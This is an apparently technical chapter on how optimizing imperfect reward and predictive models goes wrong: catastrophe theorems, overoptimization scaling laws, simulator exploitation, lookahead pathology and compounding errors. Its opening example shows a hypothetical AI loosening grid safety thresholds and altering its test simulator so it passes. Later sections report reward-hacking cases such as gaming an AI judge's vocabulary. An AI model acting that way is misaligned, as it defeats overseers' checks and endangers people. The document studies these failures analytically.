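Designers can correct an omission or a wrong weight once they find it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system would find too many such errors for designers to correct in advance. In one of their examples, an AI system maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

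Marklund and colleagues model a designer with a true reward function r*, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂ without knowing the details of the environment. The system knows the environment fully and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Their theorems cover only objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist, and not objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating people.

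Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, that lies between two baselines. The higher baseline, V₀, is the best expected true reward achievable by a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, V̄, is the expected true reward when a highly capable system optimizes a reward function chosen without any such information. A robot that did this might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is near zero and V₀ is well above it.

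Their first theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward function if performance is to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

In the formula, I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. D(q ‖ s) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities q and s, given by D(q ‖ s) = q × log₂(q/s) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − s)). The term p measures attainability. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system aiming for it would achieve it, and p is the highest such chance.

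A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is independently safe with probability s and attainable with probability p, and the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The system will take the outcome the proxy ranks highest in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy must rank a good outcome highest in every group. Without information about safety, the top-ranked outcome in a group is safe with probability s. Raising that probability to V† takes at least D(V† ‖ s) bits per group.

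With s = 0.01, V† = 0.5 and p = 10⁻⁶, each group needs about 2.33 bits, for a total of about 2.3 million bits. The general theorem, which adds σ̄/2 to the baseline, gives a weaker limit of about 1.1 million bits. Either amount is less data than a typical phone photograph. A yes-or-no comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible.

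| Safe fraction of outcomes | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1.7 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 0.29 terabytes |

The information a designer must supply grows only sixfold when safe outcomes become ten million times rarer, but a thousandfold when outcomes become a thousand times harder to attain. With safe fractions like these, the claim that no designer could supply enough information therefore depends on attainability being far below one in a million.

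Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is much larger for the coding system. An outcome there is the entire record of what the system will observe. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of them. But the formula counts only the bits needed to find some safe record, and there may be very many safe records. For finding one to take a terabyte, safe records would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if the count includes every possible string of data, since nearly all such strings are noise, but a designer could reject most noise with a short rule.

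### The assumption that outcomes are unrelated

The first theorem excludes a short rule of that kind because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another is bad. Real value models generalize, and people rely on this whenever they train one from examples.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and partly address it. Their second theorem divides the outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The lower limit keeps its form, except that p becomes the chance that a capable system can reach a cell. They argue that generalization is unlikely to help much. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, a whole cell is no easier to reach than one of its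 members, and the requirement stays as large as before.

The minimum depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million. If the outcomes in a cell are always attainable together, the minimum remains 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the system can reach at least one outcome in a given cell about 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. A minimum that low is no longer a reason to think a simple value model would be unsafe, though it doesn't prove that one would be safe. Many broad descriptions of good outcomes, such as "the grid stays on and nobody tampers with the safety equipment", seem achievable in most environments. The theorem is more worrying for goals whose good outcomes can't be grouped so easily.

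Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a penalty keeps the system close to the best policies that use no information. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive level of optimization pressure that together perform better than V₀. This requires only that some of these uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. The law supports limiting optimization as a remedy, but it doesn't show how to find the right level or how large the gain would be, and the gain might be tiny.

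### Low training error and high regret

Information alone does not make a value model reliable, because the information may concern the wrong outcomes. As the case with 1,000 actions showed, a value model can have a low average error on its training data and still be badly wrong about one action. If the average error is δ and an action makes up a share p of the data, the error on that action can be as large as δ/p. The basic guarantee limits regret to twice the largest error, so

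regret ≤ 2δ / p_min

where p_min is the share of the rarest available action. Suppose the average error is 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. If every available action makes up at least 1% of the data, the regret is at most 2 points. If one action appears only once in a million cases, the error on it could span the entire scale, and the formula guarantees nothing. To keep regret below 10 points, the developer would need an average error below 0.000005 points.

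A low enough training error ensures low regret, but how low it must be depends on how rare the relevant actions are in the data. For any average error above zero, there is a set of actions and a data distribution over them for which the reward model has that average error and the optimized policy is still terrible. Training error puts no limit on the model's error for an action that never appears in the data.

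Keeping the policy near the base distribution helps less than it might seem. A policy that takes a one-in-a-million action half the time can have a KL divergence of only about 6.2 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the base distribution. Best-of-N sampling with 60,000 candidates has a divergence of about 10 nats, yet it takes that action at most 6% of the time, because drawing N candidates can raise an action's probability at most N-fold. Policies at similar distances from the base distribution can therefore carry very different risks.

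### Measured curves

In practice, reward models often fail gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in their 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held back a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either Best-of-N or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores.

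Gold scores rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β as constants fitted to the data, the curves were

Best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Beyond those points, the optimized language model is worse than the original. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the Best-of-N formula using runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

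Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence whether the language model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, although this result may depend on the training settings.

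The decline also helps identify the kind of error. If the proxy equalled true value plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attributed most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization reaches answers unlike those in the training data. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on the held-back pairs are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. This finding doesn't contradict the argument about rare actions, because all their reward models learned from similar data.

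The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true value and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

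### Other shapes than rise and fall

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true value may change as optimization against an imperfect proxy increases: it may rise throughout, rise to a peak and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple example of true value rising throughout. If the proxy adds the same constant to every score, the ranking stays correct and a larger N can only help.

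Wahi also reports a real case in which the proxy rose but measured performance did not change. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for a language model that looked for defects, and an AI judge assessed the model's reasons. One rewrite raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

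Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true value has at most one turning point under Best-of-N if the true reward is bounded and non-negative. If this were right, a developer who saw true value rise and then start to fall would know that it would never recover. But the theorem needs a further condition, as a counterexample shows. Suppose all answers are ranked by proxy score. The bottom half are worthless, and those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good. Those from there to the 99.99th percentile exploit a flaw and are worthless, and those above are good again because only excellent answers score so highly. As N increases, true value rises, falls and then rises again.

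| Candidates (N) | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 500 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

True value changes direction twice here. For Best-of-N, the claim does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but developers rarely know whether it does at the top of the range, where they have the fewest examples. In this case, the proxy would look excellent in a test that stopped at 6 candidates and useless in one that stopped at 500.

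### Separate budgets for data and optimization

The curves of 2022 didn't show clearly how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the two as separate budgets. M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the policy may have from its base distribution. In their mathematical model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. The average gain in true value over the base policy is then at most

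σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The divergence budget and the number of comparisons each limit how much a policy can gain. A policy with a divergence of K from a base policy that contains no information about the rewards can gain at most σ × √(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so a policy can at best choose the highest-reward answer among those 2pM. The expected maximum of n normal draws is about σ × √(2 ln n), which limits the gain to about σ × √(2 ln(2pM)). The same formula describes expected disappointment in the optimizer's curse.

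More data therefore helps very slowly. Even if every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data ceiling only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also implies that K should grow in line with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger K adds only risk.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, applied Best-of-N to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded each proxy's highest gold score at any N. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

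The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M rather than its square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish between the two curves. The test did favour the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to roughly 95%. The experiments also used gold scores to locate each peak, which a developer with only a proxy wouldn't have.

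The mathematical model alone does not imply a decline. To show that a policy can come near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each answer at its expected true value given the data. Under such a proxy, any policy that uses only those data has an expected score equal to its expected true value, so with more optimization the gain levels off but never falls. This proxy is a form of the shrinkage correction for the optimizer's curse. A decline appears when the reward model's scores are more favourable than the data justify.

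The model of Aouad and colleagues differs from the catastrophe theorems in what it assumes about a system that knows nothing about the designer's values. In their model, optimizing an arbitrary goal gives the same average result as the base policy, so the designer only misses a possible gain. Marklund and colleagues assume that optimizing an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing. The first assumption suits a program that chooses among answers a language model would have written anyway. The second is more plausible for a system that can act on the world in ways nobody has tried.

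### Whether a system must search for its evaluator's mistakes

All these results describe a system that searches for whatever its value model scores highest. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objects that an agent need not search for inputs that maximize its value model's score. A doctor who wants her patients to recover uses her judgment to assess treatments. She doesn't look for the medical chart that would most convince her that a patient is well, and she would consider it a failure to be fooled by one. An AI system might likewise use its value model to compare a few sensible plans, without searching all possible plans for the one with the highest score.

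The objection is right about what the theorems cover. Neth remarks that even modelling AI systems as utility maximizers is controversial. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained for a limited time and then deployed with fixed parameters does not explicitly optimize such an objective when in use. Some researchers worry that it might behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the question of under what conditions it would be safe.

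Selection can exploit mistakes in a value model even when nothing is looking for them. In Best-of-N, the winning answer can exploit a flaw that neither the language model nor the reward model detects. Reinforcement learning likewise strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In both cases, the developer's procedure searches for high scores, regardless of what the finished system later does. The optimizer's curse appears even when an honest chooser compares three options, so considering only a few plans reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

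A value model that leaves something out creates a further difficulty. The doctor can recognize a misleading chart because she also knows what a healthy patient looks like. Similarly, a system can reject a plan that exploits its value model only if something else in the system shows that the plan is bad. If a system that maximizes happiness has no representation of the value of beauty, it cannot recognize that a world without beauty is a mistake. It could reach that world through a series of small improvements that each look sensible, without ever considering an extreme plan.

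## Planning with a flawed predictive model

Even a perfect value model can only score the outcomes that the predictive model forecasts, so a wrong forecast can give a plan the wrong score. The danger grows when a system compares whole sequences of actions, because there are so many of them. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. Suppose only one would reach the goal, and the predictive model forecasts that one correctly but also predicts success for one in every 100,000 failing plans. The planner then finds about ten false successes and one real one. If it picks among them at random, it fails about 91% of the time, even though the model correctly predicts whether a plan will succeed in about 99.999% of cases.

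*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how a wrong prediction could lead a robot to choose an unsafe path. As the robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind something else, its internal record loses the obstacle's location. The predictive model then forecasts a clear path, the planner selects it for that reason, and the robot may detect the obstacle too late to stop.

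### A simulator with harmless monsters

The best-known experimental case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained neural networks on them to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned simulator and tested it in the real game.

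In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller's movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The simulator was trained only on random play, so it was unreliable in the unusual situations that the controller's training led it into. The controller also had access to the simulator's internal state, which made flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

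Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to exploit by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random the simulated future is. The table gives average survival for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
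| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A controller that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game. Anyone who picked the controller with the highest simulated score would have got one that did no better.

Exploitation explains only part of the gap at the lowest temperature. At that setting the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any behaviour earned a near-perfect score and dodging gave no advantage. A predictive model can thus ruin a plan by leaving out a danger, even if the planner never searches for a loophole. Scores in the real game rose with temperature up to 1.15 and then fell, and Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only because they could test each controller in that game.

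### Why accuracy is the wrong yardstick

Making the predictive model more accurate can lead to worse choices. For the traveller with a meeting to reach, the train was truly worth 76 points, the flight 60 and the car 48. Suppose one model is wrong only about the car, giving it a 10% chance of arriving in time when the true chance is 60%. A second model is wrong only about the flight, giving it a 77% chance when the true chance is also 60%. Averaged over the three options, the first model's error is 16.7 percentage points and the second's is 5.7. With the first model, the system still books the train. With the second, it scores the flight at 77, one point more than the train, so it books the flight and loses 16 points.

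A much smaller error can reverse the ranking of two trains of almost equal value, but the traveller loses little by taking the wrong one. Small errors do serious harm when they concern rare disasters. Suppose a coach arrives just in time on 999 days out of 1,000 and crashes on the other, losing 100,000 points. Its expected value is about −20. A predictive model that leaves out the crash is wrong on only one day in 1,000, but it leads the system to value the coach at 80 points and choose it over the train, for a regret of about 96. A model could also be badly wrong about next week's weather at the traveller's home without affecting the booking.

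A model's average accuracy is little help in judging a plan unless the tester also knows which actions the planner will compare and what is at stake in each. Certifying a comparison between two plans can be easier than certifying the whole model.

### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a predictive model to forecast the next step accurately, but they use it to choose good actions. Lambert and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that more accurate one-step forecasts were not reliably associated with better control, and that a model with lower prediction error could even produce worse control. According to *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), they argued that the training objective should account for the decisions the model will be used to make.

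The mismatch persists in newer models that predict a compressed internal description of the next observation instead of its pixels. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training one such model for five rounds and tested its predictions and planning after each. They ran this training three times. In a task that involves pushing a block into place, the first round cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four rounds, the error fell by another 11%, but planning success rose only to 94.7%. Across the 15 versions saved at the end of a round, the correlation between one-step error and planning success was −0.01.

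Success stayed flat even though the task still left room for improvement. When the block started in places that were rare in the training data, success began at 80%, rose to 89% after the first round and ended at 87.5%. In another task, moving between two rooms, cutting the error by 93% left planning success essentially unchanged.

These results are stronger evidence against using one-step error to choose between good models than against the value of accuracy in general. The 15 versions' errors differed by only about 15%, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation could not detect a change in success smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit from greater accuracy. The model also predicted and planned worse in regions where its training data were sparse, so large errors probably mattered there.

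Better multi-step prediction doesn't guarantee better planning. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that on a simulated lunar landing task, multi-step prediction error kept falling while the planner's real score could rise and then collapse. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that judging a predictive model mainly by the realism of its generated video has the same problem, since a realistic video may still show the wrong consequence of an action.

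In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prediction explains why prediction training improves language-model agents. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters in a text simulation of household tasks. One version learned to predict what would happen after each action. Another learned from observations that belonged to different actions, and a third received random rewards. The table gives results for tasks in which the prompt listed the permitted actions.

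| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The agent trained on mismatched observations predicted far worse than the untrained one but completed three times as many tasks. When the prompt did not list the permitted actions, it also did better than the agent trained on true observations, completing 14.5% of tasks against 9.0%. All the trained agents considered more alternatives before acting and repeated themselves much less, which may account for much of the gain. An agent's success after prediction training is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to predict. But the study doesn't show that a planner can do without good forecasts, because these agents did not search through forecasts for the best plan.

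One response to the mismatch is decision-aware learning, which trains the predictive model to be accurate where accuracy affects decisions. Value-aware methods, for example, give more weight to forecasting errors that change the estimated value of an outcome. In the travel example, such a method would give more weight to errors about the coach's crash risk than to errors about next week's weather. But these weights depend on the value model. If the value model ignores crashes, training won't reward the predictive model for forecasting them. Wang and colleagues warn that models that keep only the information needed for a task may omit facts needed for safety.

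### Scores for states that cannot exist

A value model can be right about every real situation and still lead a planner to choose badly. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and gains 20 for hitting a bullseye or 10 for hitting another part of a target. The explosion on the screen shows how much the player has won.

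In one version, the predictive model forecasts each pixel from a small patch of pixels around it. For some pixels the patch is too small to include a bullet just below the target, so the model forecasts an explosion with the wrong shape. Someone who knows the rules might write a value model that gives points for correct explosions and zero for any other picture. This value model correctly scores every picture the game can produce, but it gives the misshapen explosion zero points. The planner therefore calculates that shooting at a bullseye would lose 1 point overall, when it would really gain 19.

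More data from the real game could not correct this mistake, because the misshapen explosion never appears there. A value model could give it any score and still be perfectly accurate about the real game. The best score for planning is probably 20, because the explosion represents a bullseye in this predictive model's forecasts.

Talvitie's remedy teaches the value model what such pictures mean:

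1. Start the real game and the predictive model in the same state.
2. Carry out the same sequence of actions in both.
3. At each step, pair the picture the model forecasts with the points the real game awards.
4. Train the value model on these pairs.

A mathematical bound supports the method. Let s_t be the real state at step t, z_t the forecast state, a_t the action, R the real reward and R′ the reward the value model assigns. The average error in the value of an imagined plan is then at most

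Σ g^(t−1) × average of |R(s_t, a_t) − R′(z_t, a_t)|

where Σ sums over the steps of the plan and g is the fraction by which each step of delay multiplies a payoff. The bound contains no separate penalty for forecasting the wrong picture. If the rewards match at every step, the plan gets the right value even when every forecast picture is wrong. The proof assumes that the real environment is deterministic and that the imagined plan chooses its actions without looking at the state.

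Talvitie compared the remedy, a value model trained on forecast pictures, with the handwritten value model and one trained only on real pictures, averaging results over 50 trials. When the patches were too small, planning with the handwritten value model failed, even after Talvitie trained the predictive model to cope with its own earlier errors. With the same predictive model, the value model trained on real pictures performed poorly, but the one trained on forecast pictures did about as well as a planner with a perfect predictive model. Training on forecast pictures also gave the best results in another version of the game, where the bullseyes moved from side to side in a way the predictive model couldn't forecast.

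The remedy has drawbacks for a principal who wants to check the system's reasoning. The value model learns to compensate for one predictive model's mistakes, so switching to a better predictive model could make the system's choices worse until someone retrains the value model. Talvitie notes that the forecasts that best predict the real environment's rewards might even be unrelated to that environment, in which case a person who inspected them would learn little about what the plan would do. The method also needs the real rewards, so it can't help if the principal doubts whether those rewards measure true value.

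### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Planners usually look several steps ahead because some consequences take time to appear. Around 1980, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found games in which looking further ahead led to worse moves, an effect now called lookahead pathology. The rules of these games are known, so the program predicts the result of every move perfectly. The errors come from the scores it gives to the last positions it examines.

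The programs used minimax search. Each one searched a fixed number of moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards on the assumption that it would take the highest-scoring move on its own turns and its opponent would take the lowest-scoring move on the others.

Suppose the program misjudges each final position with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that a player has two moves that both lose. The program wrongly sees a win if it misjudges at least one of them. The probability of that is

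1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

Taking the maximum has almost doubled the error, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. In a position with one winning and one losing move, the program rates the position as lost only if it rates the winning move incorrectly and the losing one correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

These errors affect the program's next choice. The table shows the same calculation for a game in which every winning position offers two moves, exactly one of which wins. The middle columns give the errors in the program's judgments of the positions right after its next move, and the last column gives its chance of choosing the winning move if it breaks ties at random.

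| Moves searched | Lost position judged won | Won position judged lost | Winning move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 26% | 27% | 73% |
| 7 | 35% | 38% | 64% |
| 9 | 39% | 48% | 57% |

A program that looks nine moves ahead does little better than chance, even though it evaluates the positions where its search stops as accurately as a program that looks one move ahead. If it searched to the end of the game, it would play perfectly, because it would be using actual results instead of estimates.

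### Why chess mostly escapes

The calculation assumes that final positions are equally hard to judge at every depth. In this game, a three-move search would match a one-move search if it misjudged its final positions about 5.4% of the time instead of 10%. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, written in the 1980s) recounts Pearl's finding that avoiding the pathology in the games he studied required accuracy to improve by more than 50% with each further level of search. Few scoring rules improve that fast by themselves. But in chess, a deeper search also reaches more checkmates and other positions whose exact value can be determined. Pearl called these positions traps and suggested that they offset the errors.

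Abramson tested the idea on board splitting, a game Pearl had invented. Two players start with a square board filled at random with ones and zeros. They take turns dividing it into equal parts and keeping one, until a single square remains and its number decides the winner. The usual program scored a board by counting its ones, which was fairly accurate for individual boards but could produce the pathology in large games. Abramson added a rule that recognized some certain wins early, such as a complete row of ones. He ran 100 random games at each search depth, and the new program did not show the pathology in any setting where the original had.

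Nau also proposed that the pathology depends on how similar the values of neighbouring positions are. In board splitting, the values of two positions that follow from the same position are independent. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead after the next move, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. In 2010, Nau and colleagues combined the explanations. They found that the pathology was strongest when players had many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions had unrelated values, and when the scoring rule used few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but they found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

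### Monte-Carlo tree search

Many planners now use Monte-Carlo tree search, which became prominent through programs that play Go. It grows its search tree one position at a time, usually concentrating on promising moves, and values each move by averaging the scores of the positions examined after it. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether more search could also make the method's decisions worse.

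"Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search" introduces games with an adjustable critical rate. Whenever a player can win, at least one move keeps the win, and the critical rate is the chance that each other move throws it away. The paper proves that at a critical rate of 1, searching further can lead to worse choices even if the program scores every position perfectly. The proof considers a program that explores so widely that it examines all moves about equally. With two moves per position, the share of positions that are wins for the player starts at 100% after the right move and 0% after the wrong one. The gap halves with each further move, and after five further moves the shares are about 69% and 66%. The program averages the scores of the positions it examines, so including more of these distant positions makes the two moves harder to tell apart.

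For a search of 10,000 positions, the theorem requires an exploration setting of about 233,000, while programmers typically use values near 1. But in experiments with 500 artificial games per setting, Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the pathology at much lower values. At a critical rate of 1, it appeared with every exploration setting they tried. At 0.9, it was clearest when players had many moves and the program explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

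Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess program to estimate critical rates in chess. Between 40% and 50% of the sampled positions had rates above 0.9, so forgiving positions cannot be the only reason chess avoids the pathology. Unlike the artificial games, chess has a mixture of high and low rates that changes during play. They left open whether the pathology affects Monte-Carlo tree search in real applications. They recommended that users plot decision quality against the amount of search before deploying such a planner, which is possible only where someone can judge the decisions independently.

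### Matching the planning horizon to the model

If the predictive model is also flawed, a long horizon adds a further risk, because forecasts usually become less accurate with each step. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that a system with a poor model may choose better if it plans over a shorter horizon than the one that matters. The best horizon lengthens as the system gets more data. They compared the effect to overfitting, in which a statistical model learns the noise in its data. With a longer horizon, more policies could turn out to be the best one, so chance errors in the model have more ways to affect which policy the system chooses.

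A simple bound shows the trade-off. Suppose each step pays between 0 and R points, and each one-step forecast misplaces at most a share t of the probability. If each step of delay multiplies a payoff by g, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − g) steps. Let H be the effective horizon of the payoffs the principal cares about and h the shorter one the system uses to plan. The regret is then at most

R × (H − h) + 2 × t × R × h × (h − 1)

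The term with H − h covers the later payoffs that the planner neglects. The rest is twice the largest error that the forecasts can cause, as in the basic guarantee for a single choice. The bound is lowest at

h = 1/(4t) + 1/2

provided this lies between 1 and H. A forecasting error of 0.1% gives an effective horizon of about 250 steps, an error of 1% about 25 steps and an error of 5% about 5 steps. The bound is loose, so these figures are not recommended settings, but they illustrate how quickly a less accurate model can shorten the useful horizon.

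A single horizon is a crude limit if the model knows some situations much better than others. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a method that looks further ahead where experience supports the forecasts. Their predictive model produces an amount of evidence, E, for each imagined step, and they define its doubt as 2/(2 + E). A penalty during training pushes E towards zero unless observed transitions support it. Trust in a step is roughly one minus its doubt, scaled so that full trust equals 1. The planner scores a plan as

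Σ g^k × C_k × r_k + g^n × C_n × v

where r_k is the forecast payoff after k steps, C_k is the product of the trust in those steps, n is the length of the plan, and v is the estimated value of everything after its end. With 198 units of evidence for each step, the doubt is 1% and a payoff keeps its full weight. With 18 units the doubt is 10%, and a payoff ten steps away keeps only about 39% of its weight, before the usual reduction for delay.

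In one experiment, the doubt measure raised an alarm before all 20 falls of a simulated walker, while a common measure based on the spread of the predictions raised none. In a navigation test, a system that acted on its level of trust in its predictions reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the original system. Wen and colleagues describe the navigation test as a controlled case study, so the result shows that the method can help but not how often it will. The protection also depends on doubt being high where the forecasts are wrong.

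The scoring formula works best when payoffs are positive, because lower trust then lowers a plan's score. If a payoff is negative, lower trust raises the score instead. A predicted loss of 100 points with a trust of 0.1 counts as a loss of only 10, so the planner would choose it over a well-understood loss of 20. Wen and colleagues also describe a veto that makes the system abandon a course of action when its trust collapses, which could block such a plan. A designer could instead measure every payoff upwards from the worst possible outcome, so that lower trust never raises a plan's score.

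## How errors build up over a long series of decisions

The basic guarantee limits the regret of a single choice. But a system that repairs a program or runs a warehouse makes hundreds of choices, and its earlier choices help create the situations it faces later. A small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance that the whole task fails. How quickly this happens depends on whether one mistake makes the next more likely and whether the system can undo its mistakes.

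### When every step must succeed

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The system completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln s / ln p

| Success at each step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
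| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. The table also shows how much shorter tasks must be when high reliability is required. A system that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task half the time, but a principal who needs 99% success can trust it with only one step.

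Sinha and colleagues note that the formula assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, and that real language models meet neither condition. The formula is still a useful baseline, because when results depart from it, errors affect one another, the system repairs some of them, or some steps are harder than others. No accepted theory replaces it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on AI agents, which are systems that take many actions toward a goal, and lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. The survey also observes that the software around a language model, which runs its tools and stores its notes, often limits how long a task the model can finish. The success rate p therefore describes the whole system and can change when a developer replaces that software.

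### How forecasting errors grow

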